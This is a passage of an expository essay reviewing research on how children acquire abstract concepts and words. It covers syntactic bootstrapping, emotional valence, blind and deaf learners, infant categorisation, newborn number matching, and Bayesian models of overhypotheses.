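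4. "Know" and "say" fit the same structure, so she needs other clues to tell them apart, such as whether Daddy is speaking and whether the dog really turns out to be hungry.

Gillette and colleagues tested how much each kind of evidence helps. They took 24 common verbs from films of eight other mothers and divided 120 students into six groups. One group read the mothers' sentences with nonsense words in place of the nouns and verbs, but with the word order, endings and small grammatical words left intact. "Do you think the baby is sleeping?" might become "Do you GORP the flurg is blicking?"

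| Evidence the students received | Verbs identified |
|---|---|
| Short silent clips | 7.7% |
| Nouns from each sentence, in alphabetical order | 16.5% |
| Clips and nouns | 29% |
| Sentences with nonsense nouns and verbs | 51.7% |
| Sentences with only the verb replaced by nonsense | 75% |
| Those sentences and the clips | 90.4% |

Students who read nonsense sentences did much better than those who saw the clips and a list of real nouns. The first group was right 90 per cent of the time for verbs about what goes on in people's minds ("see", "look", "want", "know", "like" and "think"), compared with 40 per cent for the other verbs. Sentence structure therefore helped most with the kind of verb that was hardest to guess from the clips.

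In the table, the gain from clips to nouns and the final gain from 75 to 90.4 per cent could both be due to chance. There may have been too little room left for improvement to show a clear final gain. The first row may make watching look less useful than it is, since the longer clips in the earlier experiment led to 15 per cent correct.

The students had a big advantage over toddlers because they already knew the English verb "think" and the kinds of sentence it appears in. They could try familiar verbs in the gap until one fitted. So the experiment shows that the sentences contain evidence about the verb's meaning, but not that children use it. Gillette and colleagues cite other studies suggesting that they might. In some, 17-month-olds looked at different pictures depending on whether they heard that Big Bird was tickling Cookie Monster or the reverse. In others, toddlers used the structure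 of a sentence to interpret a new verb.

Syntactic bootstrapping also assumes that the child can already form the idea of thinking. "Do you GORP the flurg is blicking?" indicates that gorping relates a person to a statement, but someone with no notion of belief could hardly get one from that sentence. The theory explains how a child could find the word for an idea she has, but not where the idea came from. It does make the late arrival of the word "think" weaker evidence that the idea arrives late.

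### Whether feelings help

Sentence structure is less useful for abstract nouns. "Justice" appears in many of the same structures as "sugar", so a child could not tell from structure alone that justice is invisible and sugar is sweet. Another proposal is that children begin to learn abstract words through emotion. A child who often hears "love" while someone cuddles her can connect the word with a feeling, much as she connects "ball" with the sight of a ball. Once she knows that some words name inner states, she may learn others more easily.

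Ponari and colleagues looked for signs of this in adults' estimates of when they had learned some 13,000 words. Adults estimated that they had learned both pleasant and unpleasant abstract words earlier than neutral ones. Among concrete words, they gave earlier estimates only for pleasant ones. But adults also use far more pleasant words than unpleasant ones when speaking to children, which could explain part of this pattern.

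School vocabulary tests show a similar but very small effect. Reggin and colleagues analysed 9,916 words and found that emotion was more closely related to early learning for abstract words than for concrete ones. They tested whether six properties, including emotion, mattered more for one kind of word than for the other. Together, these differences explained only 0.75 per cent of the variation in when students learned words, while the full model explained about 43 per cent. The researchers also found emotion ratings for 42 abstract words that children often know before the age of three, and 18 of these were emotionally neutral.

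Ponari and colleagues also directly tested 60 English schoolchildren aged six to eleven. The children heard 48 real words, half of them abstract, and 48 invented ones. They helped a cartoon alien learn English by pressing thumbs-up for words they knew and thumbs-down for made-up ones. Of the 51 children included in the analysis, only those aged eight and nine benefited from a word's emotional content. They recognised pleasant abstract words more often than neutral ones (*p* = 0.03), but had no reliable advantage for unpleasant words.

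This is weak evidence, because that age group had only 16 children and the researchers made many comparisons. The six- and seven-year-olds showed no effect, which also fits poorly with the theory, since feelings should help most at the beginning. The researchers suggest that these children knew too few of the words for an effect to show.

Later experiments also found effects of emotion, though not always the same ones. Reggin and colleagues describe a study of children aged five to seven in which only the six-year-olds responded faster to pleasant abstract words than to neutral ones. *Effects of Emotional Valence and Concreteness on Children's Recognition Memory* (Kim, Sidhu and Pexman, 2020) tested how well seven- and eight-year-olds remembered words they had heard. As the theory predicts, emotion affected their memory only for abstract words. But the children remembered the unpleasant words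 best, while the earlier studies had found an advantage for pleasant ones.

These experiments used words that many of the children already knew. To test learning more directly, Ponari, Norbury and Vigliocco (2020), in *The role of emotional valence in learning novel abstract concepts*, taught new abstract words to children aged seven to ten. Children up to the age of eight or nine learned emotional words, such as "tyranny", better than neutral ones, such as "trend". According to Reggin and colleagues, however, the younger children defined the emotional words more accurately than the neutral ones but were no better at telling them from invented words.

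In the teaching study, some children had lessons that emphasised emotion, and others had more factual lessons. The type of lesson made no difference to how much they learned, so the researchers concluded that the emotion in a word's own meaning matters, not the emotion in the lesson. Dong, Mak and colleagues object in *Emotional Words, Emotional Contexts* that even the factual lessons contained many emotional words, so both groups had an emotional context to learn from.

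They therefore used invented adjectives, such as "roific". In a preregistered experiment, 118 children aged seven to eleven read an alien's diary containing 15 such words. Each word appeared in two short entries that were both pleasant, both unpleasant or both neutral. The words assigned to each kind of entry varied from child to child, so any advantage had to come from the entries. Children later recognised 67 per cent of the words from neutral entries, 73 per cent of those from pleasant ones and 75 per cent of those from unpleasant ones. After accounting for age and for differences between children and between words, a pleasant context multiplied the odds of recognising a word by 1.39 and an unpleasant one by 1.60, compared with a neutral context.

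These effects are moderate, but they are on whether children remembered seeing the words. Without the diary in front of them, the children correctly classified words as pleasant, unpleasant or neutral only 37 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. So the emotional entries helped children remember the words but taught them little that they could recall about their meanings.

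Dong and colleagues also analysed 103,541 stories by children and found that pleasant words tend to occur near pleasant words, and unpleasant words near unpleasant ones (a correlation of 0.46). A reader could therefore learn from the surrounding words that tyranny is bad. This complicates the claim that feelings link abstract words to experience, since a learner without feelings could pick up the same pattern.

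### Whether abstract words depend more on other people

Anna Borghi and her colleagues argue that people need more help from others with abstract words than with concrete ones. Fini and Borghi (2019), in *Sociality to Reach Objects and to Catch Meaning*, compare "table" with "freedom". Tables look fairly similar, so a child can group them herself and needs other people mainly to learn the name. The first day of the holidays and a prisoner's release look nothing alike, so someone has to tell her that both are examples of freedom. Fini and Borghi think adults, too, feel less sure of what abstract words mean and are readier to ask. They also expect abstract words to involve the muscles of the mouth, because people may explain such words to themselves in silent speech or prepare to ask someone else.

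Much of the evidence concerns the role of the mouth. In an unpublished experiment that Fini and Borghi describe, adults responded more slowly to abstract words, but not to concrete ones, when they were prevented from talking to themselves. This suggests that inner speech helps adults use abstract words, but it doesn't show how they learned them.

A study of pacifiers bears more directly on learning. Reggin and colleagues report that eight- and nine-year-olds who had used a pacifier heavily when they were small were particularly slow to respond to abstract words. The researchers inferred that pacifiers had interfered with early conversation. But families that rely heavily on pacifiers may differ from others in many ways, and a child who responds slowly to a word may still understand it.

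Reggin and colleagues found that hearing a word in varied contexts was associated with earlier learning to the same degree for abstract and concrete words. If language matters more for abstract words, varied contexts should help more with those words.

Deaf children provide a better test, because many of them have little access to language early in life. Most have hearing parents, whose speech they can't hear properly and who have to learn sign language along with them. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 deaf children who had begun to learn American Sign Language from their hearing parents at between 6 and 42 months with 72 children who had learned it from birth from at least one deaf parent. The study matched the two groups on vocabulary size. The late starters did not have unusually few signs such as "think"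 and "tomorrow", which suggests that abstract words don't depend especially on early language.

In spoken language, by contrast, twenty deaf children with cochlear implants, which send sound signals directly to the hearing nerve, said fewer abstract words than hearing children with equally large vocabularies. The deaf children had started learning language late, but they also heard less clearly, so either could be the cause. When Campbell and colleagues combined the signing and speaking children, late access to language reduced the use of visual words, such as "blue", about as much as abstract ones.

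This result counts against the idea that early language is especially important for a child's first abstract words, although the late starters may have known too few of them for a difference to appear. It is weaker evidence about words like "freedom", because word lists for toddlers contain hardly any of them. Fini and Borghi expect children to learn most abstract words after the age of three, when they get better at choosing whom to ask. Their proposal seems plausible for these later words, but a good test would have to follow older children and record who explained what to them.

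### People born blind

People born blind use words for things they cannot perceive, such as "red" and "rainbow", and some psychologists once took this as a sign of confusion. *Lexical References to Sensory Modalities in Verbal Descriptions of People and Objects* recounts how the psychologist Cutsforth asked blind children to list the attributes of various objects. Those blind from birth mentioned visual attributes in 48 per cent of their answers. Cutsforth thought that using words with no basis in the senses blurred the children's thinking. Later research weakened his view. For example, blind and sighted children did not differ on a word-association test.

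Landau and Gleitman (1985) studied Kelli, a blind girl who was using "look" and "see" often and appropriately by the age of three. When they asked her to look up, she raised her hands, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds turned their faces upwards. When they told her to touch an object but not look at it, she tapped it, and when they told her to look at it, she explored it with her hands. She took "look", when applied to herself, to mean something like "find out about with the hands". She also understood that other people could see things without touching them. Landau and Gleitman suggested that sentence structure had helped her learn the verbs, because the situations in which her mother used them were not distinctive enough by themselves.

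Kelli could connect "look" with touch, but she had no such substitute for colour. She still learned something about colour words, and Campbell and colleagues note that she knew ideas do not have colours. Adults born blind know much more. They associate blue with cold and red with heat, much as sighted people do. They also judge the similarity of words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" almost exactly as sighted people do.

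Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested what blind people know about the appearance of animals. They asked 20 adults born blind and two groups of sighted adults to order animals by size and height, and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people agreed substantially, though not perfectly, about everything except colour. Yet sighted people found colour easiest to put into words, so if blind people had mainly memorised descriptions such as "elephants are grey", they should have known colour best.

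The researchers concluded that blind people work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. For example, someone who knows that bats are mammals can infer that they have fur, and someone who knows that bats fly may infer that they are shaped like birds. Colour is harder to infer, since a mammal may be grey or brown. These blind adults seem to have used the kind to fill in what they had never seen, whereas Locke's child goes from individuals to the kind.

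Ordinary language contains some information about colour even when nobody states it outright. Campbell and colleagues cite a study by Lewis and colleagues in which patterns in text helped predict which colours people matched with which animals, and predicted blind people's answers better than sighted people's. Text-only models depend on such patterns for any information they have about appearance.

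Campbell and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study in which blind adults responded differently to words for things they could not perceive, such as "rainbow", than to abstract words such as "freedom". Their responses to "rainbow" also differed from their responses to "rain", which they could feel and hear. The difference between concrete and abstract words therefore depends on more than whether someone can perceive the thing. A blind person can still know that a rainbow has a shape and a place in the sky.

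### Blind toddlers' vocabularies

Adults have had decades to learn from conversation, so toddlers are a better test of whether sight matters when word learning begins. Most blind toddlers have smaller vocabularies than sighted children of the same age. An earlier study by Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson compared blind toddlers with sighted children who knew as many words, and found that both groups knew much the same kinds of words. The main exception was that blind toddlers were more likely to say a visual word if they could also experience what it described in another way.

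In the 2025 study, Campbell and colleagues looked at this exception more closely, using parents' checklists for 36 toddlers blind from birth and 72 sighted children with equally large vocabularies. They compared ten visual words, seven of them colours, with ten words connected with sound, such as "moo" and "loud", and ten abstract words, such as "think", "pretend" and "tomorrow".

The blind toddlers said fewer of the visual words than sighted toddlers did, but the two groups did not differ reliably on the other two kinds. The paper describes sighted children as 7.08 times more likely to say visual words. However, that figure matches a term in the statistical model that compares two gaps, so it more likely means that the gap in odds between sighted and blind children was about seven times as large for visual words as for sound words.

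Parents may have contributed to this gap. Campbell and colleagues point out that some might assume a blind child couldn't be saying "blue" and leave the word unmarked. Blind children may also have less use for colour words and learn other words first. But some clearly do learn colour words, and the youngest whose parents reported one was only 16 months old.

The result for abstract words is more direct evidence about whether abstraction depends on perception. If children built their first abstract concepts mainly from what they had seen, blind toddlers should have had fewer words like "think" and "pretend" than sighted children with equally large vocabularies. There was no sign of this. But matching children by vocabulary size hides any delay that affects all words equally, and the blind children were on average about eight months older than their sighted matches. Blindness may slow word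 learning in general without making abstract words especially hard.

These blind learners all had experience of the world. They could hear, touch and move around, they felt hunger and pain, and they had people to talk to. Kelli learned by touch much of what other children learn by sight. The findings are compatible with Harnad's view, which requires only that some words connect to the world through the senses, and any sense can provide the connection. They count against the stronger view that each word needs the sense that best reveals what it names. No study could find people who learned language without any senses, because speech, signs, print and braille all reach a learner through one of them.

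## Experiments on whether infants form general categories before specific ones

Infants sort things into categories long before they talk. Several experiments suggest that they separate animals from vehicles or furniture before they separate dogs from cats. If so, they form general categories before specific ones, even though they usually learn to say "dog" before "animal".

### How experimenters find categories without words

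In a typical looking-time experiment, an infant sees a series of cat pictures and then pictures of two new animals side by side, a cat and a dog. If infants look longer at the dog, they have presumably grouped the new cat with the earlier ones. Mandler (2000), in *Perceptual and Conceptual Processes in Infancy*, cites work by Quinn, Eimas and Rosenkrantz in which three-month-olds distinguished cats from dogs in this way. For somewhat older infants, researchers often use toys instead of pictures and measure how long the infant examines each one.

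Sequential touching is a test that suits children from about the age of one. The experimenter puts out a jumble of toys, such as four animals and four vehicles, gives no instructions and records the order in which the child touches them. After touching an animal, a child who ignores the categories will touch another animal next 3/7 of the time, because three of the other seven toys are animals. Her runs of touches within one category will therefore average 1/(1 − 3/7) = 1.75 toys. If children's runs are reliably longer than that, they are probably responding to the difference between animals and vehicles.

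A fair test also depends on which things researchers compare. In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues found that even six-year-olds had trouble sorting pictures into clothing, furniture and vehicles, but could easily sort shirts, chairs and cars. Many psychologists concluded that specific categories come first. Mandler objects that shirts, chairs and cars also belong to three different general categories, so a child who knew only the general ones could sort them perfectly. To test whether a child has a specific category, researchers have to compare things within one general category, such as dogs and cats.

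### Animals before dogs

Using comparisons of this kind, Mandler and her colleague Laraine McDonough found that infants form general concepts before specific ones. *On the Birth and Growth of Concepts* (Mandler, 2008) reports that infants between 7 and 11 months had general concepts such as animal, furniture, plant and container, but lacked many specific ones such as dog, chair, tree and cup. In one experiment, infants of 9 and 11 months distinguished toy birds from toy aeroplanes, although all the toys had outstretched wings.

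In *Global-Before-Basic Object Categorization in Connectionist Networks and 2-Month-Old Infants* (2000), Paul Quinn and Mark Johnson found a similar order in much younger infants. After two-month-olds had seen pictures of various mammals, they looked longer at furniture than at a new mammal. But after seeing pictures of cats, they did not look reliably longer at an elephant, a rabbit or a dog than at another cat.

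Brain scans also suggest that general categories form early. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *2-month-olds see the world in a more complex way than scientists thought*, a 2026 study found that two-month-olds' brains responded differently to animate and inanimate things. With scans, researchers don't have to judge where such young babies are looking, which is difficult, but scans don't show how the babies understand what they see.

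Infants can tell pictures of dogs from pictures of cats at three months, yet Mandler thinks they have no separate concepts of dog and cat for at least another year. She explains this by distinguishing perceptual from conceptual categorisation. Perceptual categorisation happens automatically when someone sees similar things, and produces knowledge of what dogs look like. Conceptual categorisation requires attention and produces an idea of what kind of thing a dog is. Adults, too, can know things by sight that they don't know conceptually. For example, Mandler says she would have been startled to see a face with eyes higher than its ears, even though she believed for years that people's faces were like that.

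### Whether infants only sort by appearance

Critics reply that infants in the first year may have only perceptual categories. Animals have faces, legs and curved outlines, and most furniture and vehicles do not, whereas dogs and cats differ only in details. A developing visual system should therefore pick up the larger differences first. This could fully explain Quinn and Johnson's result, and they had predicted the order from simple neural networks whose only input was patterns of visible features.

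There is good evidence that young infants' categories depend closely on the pictures they are shown. After seeing cats, three- and four-month-olds treat a dog as new, but after seeing dogs they do not treat a cat as new. In *The role of bottom up processing in perceptual categorization*, French and colleagues traced this to the photographs, in which the dogs varied so much that most of the cats fell within their range. When the researchers chose pictures in which the cats varied more, the effect reversed. An infant with even a rudimentary idea of what dogs are should not have been so easily influenced by the choice of pictures.

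Visible parts matter to older children as well. In a 1998 study by David Rakison and George Butterworth, 14- and 18-month-olds separated toy animals from toy vehicles when the animals had legs and the vehicles had wheels, but not when the researchers removed these parts.

Mandler accepts that perception alone can explain the results of a given sorting experiment, but she argues that a theory also has to explain how infants draw conclusions about things. She and McDonough developed a method for testing this. The experimenter gives a toy dog a drink from a cup, then hands the infant the cup and two other toys, such as a new dog and a rabbit. If the infant gives a drink only to the new dog, she has presumably understood the event as something that happens to dogs. If she is equally likely to choose the rabbit, she may have understood it as something that happens to animals.

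Infants readily substituted one animal for another but did not use non-animals. They also extended what they had seen a dog do, such as sleeping or eating a bone, to fish and birds. In *Advancing Downward to the Basic Level*, Mandler and McDonough (2000) washed toy dishes in a sink and then offered children a different sink and a bathtub. Fourteen-month-olds did not distinguish between the two. According to Mandler, children reliably make such distinctions among household objects from the middle of the second year, and among animals and plants later.

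These children could surely see that a rabbit is not a dog, so their choice of the rabbit supports Mandler's view that children can see a difference without thinking it matters. But rabbits do drink, so a child who knew what dogs are might still be happy to give a rabbit some water. The sink and the bone are better tests, because most adults would consider the bathtub and the fish mistakes. A child might also refuse to give a car a drink just because it has no mouth. The imitation experiments make it likely that one-year-olds have some general idea of animals, but they don't show that the two-month-olds had one.

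In Mandler's theory, infants form general concepts before specific ones, but both come from perception, so abstraction does not come before experience. She thinks infants form the concept of an animal by watching how things move. Well before they can see much detail, they notice that some things start moving by themselves and respond to other things from a distance, so "animal" first means roughly "self-moving interactor" to them. They later divide this concept into dogs, cats and so on. Locke's child instead starts with ideas of particular people and reaches "animal" by leaving things out of them. Mandler says that the traditional view of development from concrete to abstract "has it the wrong way around". Her evidence supports this if "concrete" means specific and "abstract" means general.

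### What is inside animals and machines

Something similar seems to happen at a later age with things children have rarely seen. In *An Abstract to Concrete Shift in the Development of Biological Thought*, Simons and Keil (1995) ran five studies of what children expect to find inside animals and machines. Children of all the ages tested expected the insides of animals to differ systematically from those of machines. But the preschoolers were much less accurate about what was actually there, and children seemed to have more concrete expectations only by about age eight.

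Adults have plenty of knowledge like this. They may be sure that a piano and a refrigerator work differently inside without being able to draw either mechanism. Such knowledge can also help children learn. A child who expects animals and machines to differ inside will not assume that a real cat runs on batteries because her toy cat does.

The study is good evidence that a vague general belief can come before detailed ones. It is weak evidence that the belief came before experience, because preschoolers have bled, eaten meat, watched adults change batteries and heard people talk about all of these. "Abstract" here means that the children's expectations were general and lacked detail, not that they were about something unobservable, since a cat's insides can be seen when it is cut open.

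### Why "dog" can still come before "animal"

A child who has a category still needs to hear a word for it before she can name it. Roger Brown observed that adults usually call a dog "dog" rather than "animal". Infants can tell dogs from cats by sight by three months, so a toddler can attach the word "dog" to a familiar appearance. She may already have a concept of animals in general, but she has rarely heard a word for it.

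On Mandler's account, a toddler could use "dog" correctly while thinking of dogs only as animals that look a certain way. Hearing different names for dogs and cats may then help her divide the general concept of an animal into more specific ones. If so, learning the word helps her form the concept of a dog, and she could say "dog" for some time before she has that concept.

Bergelson and Swingley's finding that infants of six to nine months understand words for particular foods and body parts is hard to reconcile with Mandler's view that infants' concepts at that age are mostly very general. She could answer that the infants had connected the words only with how the things look. That may be true, but if neither sorting pictures nor understanding a word counts as evidence of a specific concept, the imitation experiments are almost the only evidence for her claim that such concepts come late.

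### Newborns who match number across sight and sound

The infants in all these studies had at least two months of visual experience. In *Newborn Infants Perceive Abstract Numbers*, Izard, Sann and colleagues (2009) tested 48 babies in a Paris maternity hospital who were between 7 and 100 hours old. For two minutes, each baby heard syllables repeated a fixed number of times, such as four long "tu" sounds, a pause, and then four "ra" sounds. The sounds continued while the baby saw four images in turn. Two images had as many brightly coloured shapes as there were syllables in each group, and the other two had a different number. Nearly all the babies looked longer at the matching images when one number was three times the other.

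Members of the original group later used much the same method in *Dissociation between small and large numerosities in newborn infants* (Coubart, Izard and colleagues, 2014), as did an Italian team in *Typical Crossmodal Numerosity Perception in Preterm Newborns* (Anobile, Morrone and colleagues, 2021).

| Study | Numbers compared | Babies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izard and colleagues | 4 and 12 | 16 | 15 looked longer at the matching number |
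| Izard and colleagues | 6 and 18 | 16 | 15 looked longer at the matching number |
| Izard and colleagues | 4 and 8 | 16 | 11 looked longer at the matching number, which could be chance |
| Coubart and colleagues | 4 and 12 | 16 | 13 looked longer at the matching number (averages of 31.6 and 22.8 seconds) |
| Coubart and colleagues | 3 and 9 | 16 | Longer looking at the matching number |
| Coubart and colleagues | 2 and 3, 2 and 6 | 48 | No reliable difference |
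| Anobile and colleagues | 4 and 12 | 24 | Longer looking at the *other* number (26.8 and 18.0 seconds), in the first half only |

Babies who do this have to ignore almost everything about what they see and hear, since a row of syllables and a group of smiling shapes have little in common except their number. The ability is only approximate and does not seem to include the number two, so it falls well short of the arithmetic that Chalmers imagines his pure thinker doing.

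The babies may also have been responding to something other than number. The researchers made the sequences of four and twelve syllables equally long, so the twelve syllables had to be shorter and faster. They kept the shapes the same size, so twelve shapes covered more of the screen than four. The babies could therefore have matched fast sounds with a large coloured area and slow sounds with a small one. A simple preference for more colour would not explain the result, because babies who had heard four syllables looked longer at four shapes. Anobile and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Leibovich and others which suggests that newborns have a sense of "more" and "less" that covers several kinds of quantity. Using that sense to match sounds with shapes would still be abstraction across the senses, though of a vaguer kind than matching by number.

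The Italian result is more troubling. The experiment tested twelve full-term babies no more than three days old and twelve premature babies between 8 and 78 days old. Both groups tended to look longer at the number that did *not* match. Infants often prefer what is new, so the researchers took this as another sign that the babies had noticed the match, but they had no clear explanation for why the preference had reversed. The shorter listening time of one minute can't explain it, because Coubart and colleagues used one minute too. The effect also disappeared when the researchers included the second half of the experiment. If longer looking in either direction counts as success, chance differences are more likely to be mistaken for a real ability.

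Recordings of brain activity give the original claim some new support. In *Neural evidence for an abstract sense of number in humans at birth*, Buiatti and colleagues (2026) played sequences of sounds to 21 newborns and then showed them images. The newborns' brains responded less strongly when the number of items matched the number of sounds, as brains often do when something repeats. *Newborn infants show neural sensitivity to changes in auditorily presented numerical information* describes a larger experiment with 104 sleeping newborns, whose brains distinguished sounds with two parts from sounds with one or three. This experiment shows sensitivity to number, but it used only sounds, so it doesn't show that babies connect number across the senses.

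Smyth and Ansari (2020), in *Do infants have a sense of numerosity?*, checked whether the published findings on number sense in infants of all ages might be flukes that journals had selected for publication. Real effects tend to produce many very small *p*-values, while selected flukes produce *p*-values spread about evenly below 0.05. The studies passed this check, including those that compared numbers across the senses, but the evidence for large numbers was weaker and came from studies with too few infants.

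It seems likely that newborns can match some kind of quantity across sight and sound, but it is less certain that the quantity is number. Of all the infant studies, these come closest to showing abstraction before experience. Apart from the premature babies in the Italian study, the babies in the matching tests had been able to see for a few days at most, so they had very little time to learn that sights and sounds can agree in quantity, even if they had already heard sounds in the womb. The ability must be either innate or learned extremely fast. If it is innate, it came before the babies' own experience, though perhaps not before their ancestors' experience, and this would be a much bigger problem for Locke's view than for Harnad's or Hayek's.

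### Nine-month-olds and the contents of boxes

By nine months, infants can also learn a general rule from very few examples. Dewar and Xu (2010), in *Induction, Overhypothesis, and the Origin of Abstract Knowledge*, took their idea from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose someone draws several white marbles from one bag, several red ones from a second and several green ones from a third. If the first marble from a new bag is blue, most people will expect the next one to be blue too. They have learned the colour of the marbles in each bag, and also that any given bag contains marbles of a single colour. Goodman called this second belief, a general expectation about what categories are like, an *overhypothesis*.

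Dewar and Xu used four boxes. The experimenter closed her eyes and took four objects from the first box, all the same shape but in different colours. She did the same with the second and third boxes, each with its own shape. From the fourth box she took an object of a new shape, such as a red star, and then either another of that shape, such as a blue star, or one of a different shape, such as a blue sphere. Infants who had learned that each box holds a single shape should find the sphere surprising and look at it longer.

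In a control condition, the experimenter took the sphere from the first box, where the other spheres had come from, and put it beside the star. The infants ended up looking at the same objects, but nothing had broken the rule. In a second experiment, each box held objects of one colour and various shapes. In a third, infants saw objects come only from the fourth box, so they could not learn a rule from the others.

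| What infants saw | Second object matches | Second object does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Each box holds one shape | 11.3 s | 14.3 s |
| Same, but the odd object comes from the first box | 11.1 s | 10.3 s |
| Each box holds one colour | 8.7 s | 11.4 s |
| Same, but the odd object comes from the first box | 10.1 s | 9.6 s |
| Fourth box only, shape | 9.1 s | 6.3 s |
| Fourth box only, colour | 7.6 s | 7.8 s |

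Infants looked reliably longer at the odd object only if they had first seen a rule that it broke. The evidence that they had learned the rule from the first three boxes is fairly good for shape. For colour, the difference between these infants and those who saw only the fourth box could be due to chance (*p* = 0.12), so they might have expected two objects from one box to match even without seeing the first three boxes.

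The differences were about three seconds, in groups of 24 and 20 infants, and a much larger project is a reason to be cautious about findings of this size. In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-olds could learn an abstract pattern in a series of syllables and recognise it in new syllables, and dozens of later studies seemed to support this. Visser, Geambașu and colleagues (2025), in *ManyBabies 3*, tested 839 infants between 5 and 12 months in 30 laboratories and found strong evidence of no effect. Their task differed from Dewar and Xu's, so the result doesn't refute the box experiments. But it shows that a finding about abstraction in infants can be widely accepted and still fail a large test.

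*Representations of Abstract Relations in Infancy* (Hochmann, 2022) suggests that infants' grasp of such patterns is limited. The study measured the pupils of infants aged 10 to 12 months as they listened to syllables. The infants could learn that four syllables were all the same and apply this to new syllables, but they failed with five or six. An adult's idea of "the same" works for any number of things. Dewar and Xu took only four objects from each box, so their infants may have relied on a similarly limited idea.

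If the result holds up, it shows that infants can acquire general knowledge early and use it to learn about something specific. After seeing twelve objects from three boxes, they had an expectation about a fourth box from which they had seen only one object. This is a problem for any theory in which a learner needs long experience of each category before she can generalise across categories. The result does not show abstraction before experience, because the infants learned the rule from objects they had just watched someone take from the boxes. They also had to be able to notice shape and colour, and to treat the four boxes as things of the same kind.

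## Simulated learners in which general knowledge comes first or late

An infant comes to an experiment with unknown inborn tendencies and months of unrecorded experience. Researchers choose what a simulated learner starts with and every example it receives. Simulations can show which orders of learning are possible and what produces them, but not how children actually learn. In two kinds of simulation, general knowledge comes before specific knowledge, while in a third, learners acquire abstract words after concrete ones, as children do.

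### Learning about bags before learning about a bag

*Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) describes a simulated learner for Nelson Goodman's bags of marbles, the puzzle that Dewar and Xu later adapted for infants. The learner has hypotheses about the proportion of black marbles in each bag and about bags in general, such as whether the marbles in a bag tend to match. It starts with a probability for every hypothesis. After each draw, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of hypotheses that made the draw likely and lower the probability of the others. Statisticians call this a hierarchical Bayesian model because the hypotheses about bags in general determine what the learner expects of each bag.

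Suppose that marbles are either black or white and that the two colours are equally common overall. Hypotheses about bags in general then differ in a single number, α, which works like a stock of imaginary marbles. If α is 10, the learner treats a new bag as if it had already drawn five black and five white marbles from it. If α is 0.1, the learner acts as if it had drawn only a twentieth of a marble of each colour. (In mathematical terms, the learner's expectation about a bag is a beta distribution with mean one half and total weight α.) After one black marble, the probability that the next is black is

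(α/2 + 1) / (α + 1).

This is 1.05/1.1 ≈ 0.95 for α = 0.1 and 6/11 ≈ 0.55 for α = 10. So nearly every bag has a single colour when α is small, and most bags are mixed when α is large.

The learner can infer α by drawing two marbles from each of several bags. Two marbles from the same bag match 95 per cent of the time if α is 0.1, and 55 per cent of the time if α is 10, so each matching pair multiplies the odds in favour of 0.1 by 1.75. After ten bags with matching pairs, five black and five white, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.75¹⁰, or about 269. A learner that started with equal probabilities for the two values would now give 0.1 a probability of more than 99 per cent.

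If the learner is then given an eleventh bag, it already expects the marbles to be the same color, but it doesn't know whether they are black or white. After seeing one black marble, it gives a probability of about 0.95 that the next is black, compared with 0.75 if it had never seen the first ten bags. One marble is very informative because the learner knew the rule about bags before it knew anything about this one.

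Kemp and colleagues' full model considers every possible α, not just two, and also learns how common each colour is. They gave it 20 marbles from each of 20 bags, ten all black and ten all white. When it received one black marble from a new bag, it estimated that 99 per cent of that bag's marbles were black. A version that couldn't learn about bags in general estimated 75 per cent, whatever the earlier bags had contained.

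The model can also learn that bags are mixed. In a 1983 study by Nisbett and colleagues, adults imagined meeting one member of an unfamiliar tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. They estimated that most of the tribe had brown skin but that far fewer were obese. The model made similar estimates after receiving data on tribes whose members shared a skin colour but varied in weight.

### How the evidence should be spread

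Kemp and colleagues also asked how best to teach the model, with a fixed number of marbles, the rule that marbles in the same bag match. They gave it 64 marbles, drawn from bags that each held a single colour. With 32 marbles from each of two bags, it learned a lot about those bags but little about bags in general. With one marble from each of 64 bags, it learned nothing about whether marbles in the same bag match, because it never saw two from the same bag. Two marbles from each of 32 bags worked best.

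This fits a training study by Smith and colleagues, who gave 17-month-olds two objects from each of four made-up categories. The objects in a category, such as "zups", had the same shape but differed in size, texture and colour. After eight weeks, the children saw an object from a new category and had to choose which of three others belonged with it. They chose the one with the same shape 70 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent in a repeat of the experiment, where guessing would give 33 per cent. Children do not normally do this at 19 months. The training also led the children to use more object names in everyday life. The model developed a preference for shape from the same eight objects.

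But the model doesn't explain why other children in the same study, who saw the same objects without hearing names for them, did not extend the rule to new categories. In the model, names matter only because they show which objects belong together. Kemp and colleagues suggest that the children who heard no names may not have realised that the objects formed categories. Alternatively, names may do something the model leaves out.

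An extended version of the model also learned that solid objects with the same name tend to share a shape, while substances with the same name tend to share a material. Its training data consisted of two examples from each of four categories, two of solid objects and two of substances, and did not indicate that there were two kinds. Children seem to know both patterns before the age of three.

Kemp and colleagues describe what a rational learner would conclude from the data, not how a brain would reach that conclusion. They mention a neural network by Colunga and Smith that learned similar preferences for shape and material without any explicit hypotheses. So a child who has these preferences need not be doing anything like the calculation with α.

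### The blessing of abstraction

In another of Kemp and colleagues' simulations, the model became more certain about bags in general than about any single bag. It is hard to compare the two kinds of certainty, though, because α and the contents of a bag are measured on different scales. Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2010), in *Learning a Theory of Causality*, made a clearer comparison by checking whether the learner's most probable hypothesis at each level was the correct one. (This is Noah Goodman, not the philosopher with the marbles.)

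Their learner had to discover how causes work in general while working out the causes in 50 systems. Each system had four parts, one of which was an intervention, something that acts on the system from outside, like a person flipping a switch. The correct theory included the laws that nothing inside a system causes an intervention and that an intervention directly affects only one part. The learner had to choose among 691 theories and, for each system, among 543 possible arrangements of causes.

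In most runs, the learner found the correct theory with fewer than 30 observations per system, before it had worked out most of the individual systems. By about 60 observations per system, it was learning the individual systems as well as a learner that had the correct theory from the start. Goodman and colleagues call this effect the blessing of abstraction. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) explains it by the amount of evidence at each level. Each observation of a system is evidence about both that system's causes and the general theory, so the theory has 50 times as many observations behind it as any one system has.

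The effect therefore depends on how many different systems the learner observes. With only five systems, the learner acquired the theory very slowly, even with many observations of each. With 500 systems, three observations of each were enough for the learner to catch up with learners that had more observations of fewer systems.

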